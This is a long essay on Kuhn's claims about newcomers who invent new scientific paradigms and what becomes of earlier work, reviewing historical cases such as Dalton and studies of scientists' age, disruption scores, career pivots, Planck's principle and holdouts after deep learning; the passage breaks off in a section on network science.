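# Kuhn's Paradigm Shifts and the Outsiders Who Overturn Scientific Fields

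## What part did Kuhn give to newcomers, and what did he say becomes of earlier work?

Thomas Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, argued that scientists in a mature field spend most of their careers on normal science, which is solving puzzles within a paradigm. A paradigm is the set of commitments their community shares or, more narrowly, the model solutions from which its members learned to work. Some results, which he called anomalies, resist explanation within the paradigm. If they persist, scientists may lose confidence that the paradigm can solve its important puzzles. This loss of confidence is a crisis, during which a new paradigm may replace the old one. Kuhn said little about who invents the new paradigm. He discussed the question in three short passages, and his claims differ slightly between them.

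### Three passages on newcomers

In a famous passage on page 90, Kuhn wrote that a new paradigm tends to emerge all at once in the mind of someone "deeply immersed in crisis". He thought the psychology of that moment might never be understood, but he noted that the inventors have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field". He was much less confident in the footnote to this sentence, where he admitted that the idea was a cliché, that he had based it on a glance at lists of great contributions, and that it "badly needs systematic investigation". He pointed to Harvey Lehman's *Age and Achievement* (1953) for useful data, but Lehman had not separated fundamental changes of outlook from other good work.

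Fifty-four pages later, Kuhn put the point more carefully. He wrote that the inventors "invariably" concentrated on the problems that provoked the crisis. "Usually", they were also so young or so new to the field that practice had committed them less deeply than their colleagues to the old rules. So he treated newness as common among inventors, but not as a requirement like immersion in the field's worst problems. In the third passage, near the end of the book, Kuhn conceded that scientific training is poor at producing people who find fresh approaches. He said this does the community little harm so long as somebody turns up with a new candidate, "usually a young man or one new to the field".

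Popular versions tend to keep Kuhn's point that innovators are often new to a field but omit their immersion in its problems. Tom Siegfried's Science News column, *Replacing paradigms requires open minds*, is a fair example. Siegfried quotes the sentence from page 90 and calls young researchers the best possible source of fresh ideas because dogma has not yet fossilised their brains. He describes crises in cosmology at some length but doesn't say that the young researchers must have worked on them. That omission starts to make ignorance of a field look like a qualification, which Kuhn never suggested.

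Siegfried's column also quotes the Harvard cosmologist Abraham Loeb, who complains that young astrophysicists spend years in insecure postdoctoral jobs and support the prevailing paradigm because its senior defenders sit on the hiring committees. Siegfried does not draw out the difficulty this raises for Kuhn. Kuhn explained the role of newcomers by saying that they have little prior practice under the old rules, so they see sooner that those rules "no longer define a playable game". If Loeb is right, newcomers can still have strong reasons to support the prevailing paradigm.

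Kuhn's claim is about the share of paradigm inventors who were newcomers. Only a tiny share of newcomers can have invented a paradigm, and nothing in Kuhn's text implies otherwise. A high share of newcomers among inventors also means little unless it is compared with their share of the whole field. If seven in ten researchers in a fast-growing field entered it within the past decade, about seven in ten of its innovators would be recent arrivals by chance. Later studies of scientists' careers have tried to make that comparison.

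### Four meanings of "outsider"

People who cite Kuhn on this subject often speak of outsiders, a word that can mean at least four things: young, new to the field, trained elsewhere, or employed elsewhere. Kuhn himself used it differently when writing about revolutions, for scientists whose own paradigm a revolution doesn't affect. Astronomers were outsiders in this sense to the discovery of X-rays, which they could accept as a simple addition to knowledge.

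Kuhn could join youth and newness with an "or" because his explanation treats both as signs that a scientist has had little practice in the field. The two usually go together, but a physicist who takes up biology at fifty is new without being young, and a researcher of twenty-eight may already have spent six years on one problem.

Newcomers trained in another field bring something that other newcomers lack. A meteorologist who turns to chemistry brings meteorologists' questions and model solutions, while a first-year doctoral student in chemistry is also new to the field but brings little to it. Kuhn does not draw this distinction in the three passages, though one of his best examples depends on it.

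Nothing in Kuhn's explanation implies that working for an outside employer makes scientists less committed to the old rules. A person can hold a doctorate in a field and work on its central problem for years while employed by a company that most of the field's members have barely heard of. Kuhn's book gives little guidance on such cases because, as he said in the preface, it leaves out the role of technological advance and of social and economic conditions except for brief asides. He also treated the professional community as the only proper judge of scientific achievement. He did not discuss what happens when the newcomer is an organisation with its own money and its own public.

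### Why the innovator needs a tradition

Before the book came out, Kuhn had already argued that a fresh perspective is not enough for scientific creativity. In 1959 he gave a talk, published as "The Essential Tension", at a University of Utah conference on identifying scientific talent. Psychologists there were praising divergent thinking, the freedom to go off in many directions. The philosopher of science Vasso Kindi recounts in *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition* that Kuhn answered them by arguing that creativity in science depends just as much on convergent thinking, the disciplined kind that builds a tradition. He said a scientist has to be "a traditionalist and an iconoclast" at once, and that research that breaks with a tradition is likely to come only from work "firmly rooted" in it.

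A result looks anomalous only to someone who knew fairly exactly what it should have been, so a person who never learned the paradigm can't notice the anomaly. As Kindi puts it, only people whom education and practice have steeped in the details of the normal can spot what has gone wrong. A more precise paradigm therefore lets them notice sooner that it is failing.

This seems to conflict with page 90, since the innovator would need both deep roots in the tradition and little commitment to it. The combination is fairly easy to explain in the young, because a recent graduate has absorbed the model solutions but has not yet built a career on them. It is harder to explain in people from another field, whose roots are in a different tradition. One possible explanation is a division of labour, in which the specialists' persistence exposes the anomaly and a newcomer resolves it. Kuhn came close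 to this when he wrote that the very rigidity of scientists gives their community a sensitive indicator of trouble, but he also wanted both tendencies in the same person.

Kuhn's argument in "The Essential Tension" may also describe an older kind of science. *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* (2024), a chapter that revisits the argument, traces it to assumptions that held for individuals working within isolated disciplines. A large team drawn from several disciplines can include both traditionalists and iconoclasts, so no single member has to be both.

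### What becomes of earlier work

Kuhn described two situations in which scientists neglect what came before them, and they belong to opposite ends of a paradigm's life.

In Kuhn's account, a field first goes through a period without any paradigm. Until Newton, writers on optics belonged to competing schools. None could take a common body of belief for granted, so each felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations and chose fairly freely which observations to explain. Electricity was in much the same state in the first half of the eighteenth century, with almost as many theories as important experimenters. Kuhn remarked that most of these experimenters read each other's works, but they still started afresh because they accepted none of it as authoritative. Newton later drew on concepts and techniques from all the optical schools when he put together the first widely accepted paradigm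 in optics.

Kuhn said that after a scientific community changes its paradigm, it rewrites its textbooks to mention only the parts of older work that look like contributions to present-day problems. He gave the example of Robert Boyle, whom chemistry textbooks credit with the definition of an element. Boyle presented that definition as a paraphrase of a traditional idea and used it to argue that elements don't exist. Students rarely find this out, because they learn from textbooks until their third or fourth year of graduate work and have no practical need to read the originals. The profession stops reading most of the books and articles based on the old paradigm. It also stops reading the people who stay loyal to that paradigm. Benjamin Franklin reported that the Abbé Nollet, once the most influential electrician on the Continent, lived to see himself the last of his sect, apart from one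 pupil.

Kuhn saw both benefit and harm in this forgetting of earlier work. It lets students reach the research frontier quickly, and he called the education built on it narrow but immensely effective for normal science. However, it also gives scientists a distorted view of the past, which they see as leading straight to the present.

Neither account implies that innovators succeed by ignoring the literature. The optical writers had no settled literature, and textbook authors cut earlier work only after other scientists have established the new paradigm. Kuhn wrote that in the period between, while the new paradigm is taking shape, scientists do something close to the opposite of ignoring earlier work. When they face a serious anomaly, they push the existing rules harder than ever to find out exactly where they fail.

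### Dalton's route into chemistry

John Dalton's atomic theory shows how this worked in one case, though the case does not fit every part of Kuhn's scheme. Eighteenth-century chemists explained chemical combination by forces of affinity between particles. They thought salt dissolved in water because water particles attracted salt particles, so they counted the solution as a compound, and the atmosphere too. Such compounds can contain their ingredients in almost any proportion, so chemists who accepted them could not also hold that compounds always have fixed proportions. When Joseph Proust claimed that they do and Claude-Louis Berthollet denied it, each had good experiments to support him. Proust considered mixtures what Berthollet considered compounds of variable composition, and the debate remained unresolved.

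Dalton came to the question from meteorology. He wanted to know how water absorbs gases and how air takes up water, and he regarded both as physical processes in which affinity played no part. He therefore had to explain, as the chemists did not, why the heavier oxygen doesn't sink to the bottom if air is only a mixture. He thought he could solve this if he knew the relative sizes and weights of the atoms, so he turned to chemistry. To calculate them, he assumed that atoms combine one to one or in some other simple whole-number ratio, from which fixed proportions followed automatically. Dalton did not consider a process purely chemical if its ingredients combined in variable proportions.

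Dalton's assumption that atoms combine in simple whole-number ratios changed how chemists read figures they already had. They had recorded two oxides of carbon as 56 and 72 per cent oxygen by weight, which shows no obvious pattern. Expressed as oxygen per unit of carbon, the figures become 56/44, or about 1.3, and 72/28, or about 2.6, so the second is about twice the first. Other figures, such as Proust's measurements on the oxides of copper, fitted badly. Proust's gave a ratio of 1.47 to 1 where the theory required 2 to 1, and according to Kuhn, chemists needed almost another generation to bring the data into line. Dalton never satisfactorily explained why oxygen doesn't sink below the lighter gases in the atmosphere.

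Dalton was new to chemistry and trained elsewhere, though not especially young. He was past forty when he began to publish his *New System of Chemical Philosophy* in 1808. He had not ignored the chemists' work, since he searched their literature for data to support his theory. But he does not clearly meet Kuhn's condition that such newcomers invariably concentrate on crisis-provoking problems. The open quarrel in chemistry was between Proust and Berthollet, and Dalton was not working on it. Kuhn himself wrote that Dalton took no interest in chemistry until the last stages of his investigations. Dalton was absorbed by the question of why gases mix evenly, which most chemists thought affinity theory already answered. Unless "crisis-provoking problems" is stretched to cover this question, "invariably" looks too strong for what Kuhn considered perhaps his fullest example of a revolution.

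Dalton later gave three incompatible accounts of how he had reached his atomic theory. All three portray him as interested from early on in the chemical problem of combining proportions, but according to Kuhn, that problem probably occurred to him only together with its solution. Dalton left out the important step, which was applying to chemistry questions that had belonged to physics and meteorology. This made him look more like a chemist than he had been. Other newcomers may have reasons to exaggerate how much they were outsiders, so their recollections of what they owed to a field are weak evidence compared with their papers and notebooks.

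### Six claims to test

As a whole, Kuhn's pattern is too loose to check against a case. It consists of six claims, and a given episode may support some of them but not others.

1. A paradigm guides the field. Signs of one are that practitioners learn from the same worked examples, treat the foundations as settled and write short papers for each other. Rival schools that keep reopening first principles count against it, and then a newcomer has no paradigm to overturn, however good the work.

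2. A crisis comes first. Kuhn listed symptoms that an observer can look for without knowing how the story ends: versions of the theory multiply, people will try anything, they voice their discontent, and they argue about philosophy and fundamentals. An unsolved problem is not enough, because every theory has some at all times. A confident field that was improving steadily when the new approach arrived would count against the claim. There is some give in it, since Kuhn allowed that two new theories began to take shape before a crisis had developed far. One was Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory, in which burning substances combine with oxygen from the air, and the other was Thomas Young's wave theory of light.

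3. The innovator is young or new but immersed in the crisis. The evidence to look for is a short record of practice in the field together with serious work on its troubled problems. Because Kuhn wrote "usually" of the newness, one veteran inventor does not refute him. An inventor who had paid those problems no attention would do more damage.

4. The sides disagree about which problems and standards count. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his dynamics because it did not explain what causes attraction, which they thought a theory of motion had to do. This is part of what Kuhn called incommensurability, the lack of a fully shared measure for comparing two paradigms. If both sides accept the same test in advance and then accept its result, the claim fails. Kuhn granted that with one set of problems and standards, scientists might settle the contest more or less routinely by counting solutions.

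5. Allegiance shifts gradually and some never convert. Copernicus won few converts for almost a century after his death, and Joseph Priestley never accepted the oxygen theory. But Kuhn's own cases vary a great deal. Few chemists hesitated over Lavoisier for more than a decade, and French resistance to the wave theory collapsed suddenly after one striking demonstration. Speed alone therefore proves little. A rapid and nearly complete conversion, with no serious holdouts, would count against the claim.

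6. Afterwards the field's history is rewritten and some explanations are lost. Chemists who followed Lavoisier stopped asking why metals resemble one another, a question that the older phlogiston theory had both raised and answered, by supposing that all metals contain a substance called phlogiston. Philosophers now call this a Kuhn loss. Kuhn also proposed a measurable sign of revolution, a shift in which older works scientists cite in their footnotes. If researchers go on citing the old literature and asking the old questions, and the new approach explains everything the previous one did, then the field has gained a great deal without a revolution of Kuhn's kind.

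## Do studies of scientists' careers support Kuhn on newcomers and holdouts?

Kuhn claimed that innovators are usually young or new to their field, and that some established scientists never accept the new paradigm. Researchers have been testing both claims against careers and citation records for about fifty years, at first with short lists of famous names and lately with databases of millions of papers. The results support Kuhn only in part. Papers by early-career scientists do show different citation patterns, but researchers disagree about whether the difference has anything to do with paradigms. Age is a poor predictor of who resists a new theory.

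### The ages of Kuhn's own revolutionaries

In "Is Science Really a Young Man's Game?" (2003), the philosopher K. Brad Wray checked how old 24 revolutionary figures named in Kuhn's book were when they made their contributions, and found that they were mainly middle-aged. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) gives his broader conclusion that middle-aged scientists made a disproportionate number of significant discoveries and young ones did not. In *Middle-Aged Scientists are Most Potent*, a short article for general readers, Wray remarks that people who think of science as a young person's game tend to have Einstein and Bohr in mind.

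Twenty-four is a small sample, and Kuhn picked these people because they illustrated his argument. It is also hard to say how old some of them were when they made their discoveries. Copernicus was seventy when his main book appeared in 1543, but he had sketched the sun-centred system about thirty years earlier. Newton did his first work on gravitation in his early twenties and published the *Principia* at forty-four.

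A bigger problem is that Wray tested only for youth, but Kuhn's claim also covers people of any age who are new to the field, as Dalton was. A middle-aged inventor is evidence against Kuhn only if he had worked in the field for a long time.

The age at which scientists make discoveries also depends on when they can start running their own research. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* reports that scientists with PhDs received their first grant as principal investigator from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) at an average age of 34.3 in 1970 and 41.7 in 2004. A 40-year-old biologist today may have had less independence than a 35-year-old had two generations ago.

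Comparisons between age groups can also mislead if the least innovative scientists stop publishing early. Ohio State University's *Scientists hit their creative peak early in their careers* describes a study of biomedical researchers in which this tended to happen, so the older group consisted largely of people who had been unusually innovative from the start. The typical researcher became less innovative over time, but the group as a whole did not seem to.

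### Early careers and disruptive papers

Later researchers used citation data instead of lists of great names. In May 2026 Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans published "Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation" in *Science*. According to Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, a summary for the University of Chicago, they studied 12.5 million scholars who published between 1960 and 2020. They measured academic age as the number of years since a person's first publication, and distinguished novelty (linking ideas nobody had connected before) from disruption (replacing established ideas with new ones). Novelty rose over the average career while disruption fell.

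The most useful result for Kuhn's claim is that, among 64,385 scientists whose careers lasted at least forty years, the chance of writing a paper in the most disruptive tenth fell with academic age in every field. Early dropouts can't explain the trend, because the group included none.

Kamal and Baten (2025), in *Beginner's Charm*, used 29 million articles from 1941 to 2020 to study beginners, defined as authors with no previous publication. Teams with a larger share of beginners scored as more disruptive in every decade and in all 19 disciplines, and teams made up only of beginners scored highest. Beginners also did better with early-career colleagues than with senior ones. However, the overall correlation was only 0.11, so the share of beginners accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in disruption scores. Teams with more beginners also received fewer citations on average, although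 their most disruptive papers received many.

The two studies have conflicting results on novelty. Cui and his coauthors found that scientists make more unusual combinations as they age, while Kamal and Baten found fewer unusual combinations in teams with more senior authors. The conflict may arise because one study follows individuals and the other compares teams, but it is still a reason to be careful with general statements about age and creativity.

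Neither study quite measures newness to a field, because academic age starts with a person's first paper on any subject. An experienced researcher who has just changed fields therefore counts as a veteran.

### What the disruption index measures

Both studies rely on the disruption index, which sorts later papers into three groups. Some cite the paper in question but none of its references, some cite both, and some cite only the references. If the numbers in these groups are *i*, *j* and *k*, the index is

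D = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*).

The index runs from −1 to 1. It is based on the idea that when a paper makes its sources obsolete, later papers will cite it without citing those sources. Cui and his coauthors wrote that the index makes Kuhn's paradigm shifts measurable.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject this. They point out that a paper needs hardly any influence to get a positive score. If only three later papers are involved, two citing the paper alone and one citing it with its references, the index is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. They also took the data that Cui and his coauthors had posted and labelled countries left unnamed in the published chart. Iraq and Nigeria came first, with positive scores for 57.5 and 56 per cent of their articles. China, which the original article presented as an example of a young and disruptive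 workforce, came 66th with 26.9 per cent. The average academic age in each of the three countries was between five and six years, so youth can't explain the gap. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that high scores may partly reflect the citing habits of small or poorly funded research systems.

The formula moves a paper's score closer to zero when many other papers cite its sources, which could produce much of this. In an invented example, two papers are each cited by ten later papers, eight that don't cite the paper's references and two that do. If the first paper drew on obscure sources that only five other papers cite, its score is 6/15, or 0.4. If the second drew on famous sources that 590 other papers cite, its score is 6/600, or 0.01. Yet neither paper replaced earlier work more than the other did. Kamal and Baten found that beginners do cite less popular work, and they read this as a sign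 of breadth. Citing less popular work would also raise beginners' scores even if their ideas were no more revolutionary than anyone else's.

The finding about age doesn't depend entirely on this index, though. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) re-tests it with several alternatives, including a measure of foundational work. All of them decline with academic age, and the measures related to disruption decline most steeply. In the paper's interpretation, the disruption index may mostly capture generalization, which roughly means packaging results so that other fields can use them, and not the capacity for paradigm-shifting research. So early-career scientists probably do write somewhat different papers, but this doesn't show that they overturn paradigms more often.

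If the index does capture the replacement of ideas, the people replacing them don't look much like outsiders. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) covers 41 million papers published between 1965 and 2024. The most disruptive papers tended to have very conventional reference lists, often drawn from the core journals of their own field. A typical pair of cited journals was the *American Journal of Sociology* and the *American Sociological Review*. In a subset of 136,831 papers with at least 500 citations, those with unusual reference lists tended to carry dominant ideas into other topics, while disruptive papers replaced them within the same topic. This fits Kuhn's argument in "The Essential Tension" that innovators need a tradition.

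Kuhn proposed that a change in which older works a specialty cites is a sign of revolution. Such a change across a whole specialty would still be good evidence that its attention had moved, but it wouldn't show why. Scientists may stop citing a theory because they have rejected it, or because it has become too familiar to need a citation. People who use a popular software tool cite the paper that introduced it and seldom that paper's sources, even if the tool leaves the theories of their field unchanged. Kuhn's fourth claim also requires evidence that two groups disagreed about which problems mattered, and someone has to read the papers to find that out.

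Averages over millions of papers are also limited because nearly all of those papers are normal science. Even most recognised breakthroughs are normal science. Larrègue and Gingras cite a 2020 study by Wuestman, Hoekman and Frenken, which found that most breakthroughs answer an existing question and agree with the current literature.

### Researchers from other fields

Sociologists had often proposed that scientists at the margins of a field innovate more than those at its centre. In "Marginality and Innovation in Science" (1983), Thomas Gieryn and Richard Hirsh tested this on X-ray astronomy and found no dependable link. Part of the difficulty was that "marginal" could mean young, recently arrived in the field or employed at an unusual place, and a scientist could be marginal in one sense and central in another.

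X-ray astronomy is also an awkward field for such a test. It grew quickly after 1962, when physicists at a private company detected the first X-ray source beyond the solar system. In a field that new, almost everyone, including the innovators, came from another field.

Forty years later, Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, studied the question using about 20 million biomedical papers, 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. They built a statistical model to predict which topics and cited journals would appear together in the next year's papers, and counted a paper as surprising if the model gave its combinations a low probability. They compared three possible sources of surprise: a researcher with an unusual career, a team with an unusual mix of backgrounds, and what they called an expedition, in which researchers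 publish for an audience far from their own discipline.

Expeditions were the best predictor of success. In biomedicine, the papers from the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be among the top 10 per cent by citations for their year. The pattern was stronger in physics and absent in patents, where inventors cross boundaries so often that doing so hardly predicts success.

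Two details make this weaker support for Kuhn than it first appears. Shi and Evans could study only papers that had passed peer review, so their data omit outsiders whose papers every journal rejected. Also, papers by Nobel prizewinners combined unusual topics but drew on a less surprising mix of journals than the average paper. Shi and Evans think this is because prize committees belong to disciplines and reward work that stays within them. It could also mean that the discoveries a field values most tend to come from inside it.

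Ryan Hill and colleagues reported a much less encouraging result in "The pivot penalty in research" (*Nature*, 2025). For each of millions of papers, they compared the journals in its reference list with those its authors had cited in their recent work, and treated less overlap as a larger pivot. About 7 per cent of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work reached the top 5 per cent by citations for their field and year, against about 2 per cent of those furthest from it. The penalty for pivoting also appeared in patents and has grown over the past five decades.

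Researchers may change topic because their work is already going badly. Hill and colleagues tried to address this by studying events that pushed people out of a topic or pulled them into one, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and still found a substantial penalty. An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the benefits of pivoting were under-explored. The reviewer also suggested that the rewards for a pivot may come later, and questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields.

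*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) shows that people who apply to a doctoral programme outside their previous discipline are at a disadvantage in admissions, even before they have a professional network or reputation to lose. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage. Applicants from other disciplines who enrolled were less likely than other students to graduate, and no more likely to achieve exceptional publication or citation impact.

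Expeditions may do so well and pivots so badly because the two are measured differently. An expedition is long if researchers publish in a journal far from their usual ones, while a pivot is large if they cite unfamiliar journals. A physicist who takes the methods and literature of physics to a biology journal has gone on a long expedition but made only a small pivot. Both results could hold if outsiders tend to succeed when they bring what they already know to a new audience and fail when they rely on knowledge that is new to them. This is a conjecture, but Dalton would fit it.

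### Rare breakthroughs and average results

Even if outsiders do worse on average, they may still produce more than their share of the very rare successes that interested Kuhn. The table below shows how this could happen, using invented numbers for a field with 10,000 research projects, a tenth of them run by outsiders.

| | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Breakthroughs (500 citations each) | 9 | 5 |
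| Solid papers (10 citations each) | 4,500 | 100 |
| Failures (no citations) | 4,491 | 895 |
| Average citations per project | 5.5 | 3.5 |

Outsiders do worse on average, and nearly nine in ten fail completely, compared with half of insiders. But they make 5 of the 14 breakthroughs, or 36 per cent, from only 10 per cent of the projects. An outsider's chance of a breakthrough is 1 in 200, five times an insider's 1 in 1,000, but it would still be a mistake to tell a particular outsider to expect one. A historian who studied only the 14 breakthroughs would notice how many outsiders there were, but not how many outsiders failed, which a funding agency would notice if it looked at all 10,000 projects.

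A study of the top 5 per cent of papers would miss this pattern. In the invented field, the top 5 per cent is 500 papers, of which 486 are solid papers rather than breakthroughs. If chance decides which of the equally cited solid papers are included, about 5.4 per cent of insiders' projects reach the top 5 per cent, compared with about 1.6 per cent of outsiders'. This gap is much like the pivot penalty, even though outsiders are five times as likely to make a breakthrough. Hill and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with Kuhn's claim.

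To support Kuhn's view rather than merely be compatible with it, however, studies would have to show that outsiders are over-represented at the extreme. This is difficult because paradigm changes are so rare that no database holds many of them. The doctoral students who changed discipline had no advantage in achieving exceptional citation impact, though that is a far lower bar than creating a new paradigm.

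### Planck's principle

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. The popular version, that science advances one funeral at a time, is a loose translation of his German, as Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* (2026) notes. Kuhn quoted Planck's remark but thought that arguments could win over most of the profession, though some scientists, especially older ones, might resist indefinitely.

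David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the principle on the reception of Darwin in "Planck's Principle" (1978). They gathered the recorded views of 67 British scientists to see who had accepted the evolution of species by 1869, ten years after *On the Origin of Species*. Age explained less than a tenth of the variation. Those who still rejected evolution were older on average, but among those who accepted it, older scientists had done so about as quickly as younger ones.

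This fits Kuhn better than Planck, since most scientists changed their minds while alive, and the minority who held out were older on average. The test is limited because scientists who left a record of their opinions may not be typical, and because accepting that species evolve was easier than accepting natural selection, Darwin's explanation of how they do. Many biologists doubted natural selection for decades afterwards.

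Later tests have had similar results. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, list Hull's study and two others from the 1990s, and conclude that there is little support for the idea that established scientists accept new paradigms more slowly. Bao and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, cite research that found the opposite in geology, where senior scientists adopted plate tectonics faster than their juniors. They suggest that the senior scientists may have had broader experience or less to lose. Loeb's complaint that young astrophysicists defer to hiring committees would fit the second explanation.

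Citation data fit Planck's view more closely. Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, followed 1.1 million scholars who had published for at least twenty years. The average age of the works they cited rose from about eight years to twelve over a forty-year career. The researchers also used a language model to classify 236 million citations by purpose. The share of papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15 per cent over a thirty-year career, and the criticism was disproportionately aimed at younger authors.

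The label "critical" is broad, covering every citation that the model classed as "contrast or compare". A scientist who writes that her method gives a different value from a younger colleague's is not necessarily resisting anything. Citing older papers is also weak evidence of resistance, since people can accept a new theory and still cite the work they grew up with. Cui, Wu and Evans say that they cannot identify the causes, but they found that scholars who worked with younger coauthors, moved to a new institution or took up new topics cited more recent work than their peers.

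Evans and his coauthors went further in the 2026 article, arguing that the end of mandatory retirement for American professors in 1994 caused US scientists to cite older literature. Larrègue and Gingras found little to support this. The difference from the United Kingdom was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, and it was roughly 0.3 years. In a second database, the average age of references between 1995 and 2024 was 10 years for the United States and 9.9 for the United Kingdom, and it had been rising since long before 1994.

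### What happens after a star scientist dies

Azoulay and colleagues studied the influence of established scientists by looking at what happened after they died. Of 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. The researchers used an algorithm that matches articles by subject to map the 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had recently worked. They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose elite scientists were still alive. Publishing had followed the same trend in both groups before the deaths, so a later divergence is good evidence that the deaths caused it.

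After a star scientist died, former collaborators published less in the subfield, while everyone else published more. In the working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that non-collaborators' output in the subfield rose by 8.6 per cent on average. The additional papers drew on different literature and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. They came mainly from people who had worked in other fields, not from the star's rivals within the subfield, which surprised Azoulay and colleagues.

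Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had been blocking these people, and fewer than 1 per cent of the dead scientists sat on an NIH panel reviewing grants. They concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a star. Entry was greatest where the star had been especially accomplished, and weaker where the surviving collaborators formed a tight network or controlled access to funding and journals.

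The study's findings differ slightly from Planck's principle, though they are often cited as proof of it. Planck described opponents who never changed their minds, but Azoulay and colleagues didn't measure beliefs. Planck also expected a new generation to take over, whereas in the study the change came from outsiders, who could have been any age. The researchers describe biomedicine as normal science and contrast it with paradigm shifts, which they think scientists would lose too much by resisting for long. They could identify only authors who worked at US medical schools or held NIH grants, so their account of who entered largely omits scientists in industry or abroad.

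The results are still useful for Kuhn's claim about newcomers, because they suggest that fear of a field's leaders keeps some capable outsiders away. If so, outsiders might have contributed more in a more welcoming field than their share among past innovators indicates.

### Machine learning researchers and deep learning

Bao and Li studied holdouts in a case that looks more like a change of paradigm. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat all its competitors at recognising objects in photographs. Over the next few years deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, displaced the statistical methods that had dominated machine learning. Bao and Li identified 5,359 researchers who had published at either of the field's two leading conferences between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers there until 2022. They scored each researcher's persistence from 0 to 100 by comparing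 the text of each year's papers with that of earlier ones. They measured a paper's impact by its citation rank among all papers at the same conference that year.

Before 2013, persistence had no detectable relation to impact. Afterwards, a 10-point rise in persistence was associated with a fall of about 1.8 percentile points in impact. More persistent researchers published more papers in both periods. Impact grew most among researchers who changed direction without starting afresh, with an overlap of 25 to 50 per cent between their new and old work. Bao and Li found no strong evidence that either impact or output declined with academic age.

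The effect is small, and the full statistical model explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in impact. The effect may also be partly circular. Deep learning papers attracted increasing attention after 2012, so researchers who stayed with other topics would have fallen in the citation ranking even if their work was just as good. Bao and Li acknowledge that a fashionable topic can raise citations regardless of quality.

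Bao and Li also argue that previously successful researchers adapted more slowly, but this depends on how success is measured. One more paper in the previous year was associated with about 3 more points of persistence, while 10 more percentile points of citation impact were associated with only 0.15. So prolific researchers tended to stay on their topics, but influential ones were hardly less flexible than the rest. Bao and Li also found that researchers with high impact one year tended to have lower impact the next, which they interpret as a redistribution of influence during the upheaval. But their model compares each researcher with his or her own average, and people usually fall back after an unusually good year even when there is no revolution.

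The most stubborn holdouts may be missing from these results. Bao and Li could calculate persistence only for researchers who published new papers at the same two conferences, and their main regressions cover only about 2,700 of the 5,359 researchers. Someone who rejected deep learning and started publishing in a statistics journal instead would have dropped out of the sample, yet Kuhn's claim is about lifelong holdouts like the Abbé Nollet.

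The people who led the change were not newcomers to machine learning either. Many founders of the deep learning conference set up in 2013 had been important contributors to the two older conferences. Two graduate students and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, built AlexNet. Hinton was in his sixties and had spent decades on neural networks while most of the field considered them impractical.

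## Why do newcomers dismiss earlier work, and are they right to?

People often complain that successful newcomers ignored what a field already knew, which can mean four different things. Some newcomers don't know the earlier work exists. Others know it but judge it a dead end, and still others use it without giving credit. Sometimes the whole field forgets the work, but only after the new approach succeeds, as Kuhn said happens when scientists rewrite their textbooks.

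The citation is missing in all four cases, so a list of references can't show which one happened. A newcomer who studied the earlier work and rejected it may have good reasons, but one who has never heard of it can be right to ignore it only by luck. Using work without credit is unfair to the people who did it, but the newcomer still benefits from their results.

### Physicists and social networks

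Social scientists began mapping networks of friends and acquaintances in the 1930s. By 1967 the psychologist Stanley Milgram had found that about five intermediaries were enough to connect two strangers. Then two papers by outsiders transformed the subject. Duncan Watts, whose doctorate was in applied mathematics, and the mathematician Steven Strogatz published the first in *Nature* in 1998. The physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert published the second in *Science* a year later.

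Watts and Strogatz wanted to explain how a network can be tightly clustered, so that a person's friends tend to know each other, and still have short paths between strangers. *The "New" Science of Networks* (Watts, 2004) describes their model, which starts with a ring in which each node has links only to its nearest neighbours, and then rewires a fraction of the links at random. With 1,000 nodes and ten links each, the average path is roughly 50 steps on the ordered ring and 3 if every link is random. Rewiring only a few links shortens the paths almost as much and leaves most of the clustering intact.

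Barabási came to the subject through the mathematics of random graphs, in which links form by chance and most nodes end up with about the same number. When his group mapped part of the World Wide Web in 1998, they found that most pages had few links and a few had enormous numbers. As Barabási (2026), in *Network Science as a Falsifiable Discipline*, recounts, he and Albert explained this by assuming that networks grow and that new nodes prefer well-connected ones. If node *i* has *kᵢ* links, the probability that a new node links to it is

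Π(*kᵢ*) = *kᵢ* / Σ*ⱼ* *kⱼ*.

If three pages have 1, 2 and 7 links, the next link goes to them with probabilities of 10, 20 and 70 per cent. Over time, the number of links per page comes to follow a power law. In the basic model, the share of pages with *k* links falls as 1/*k*³, so doubling *k* cuts the share to an eighth.

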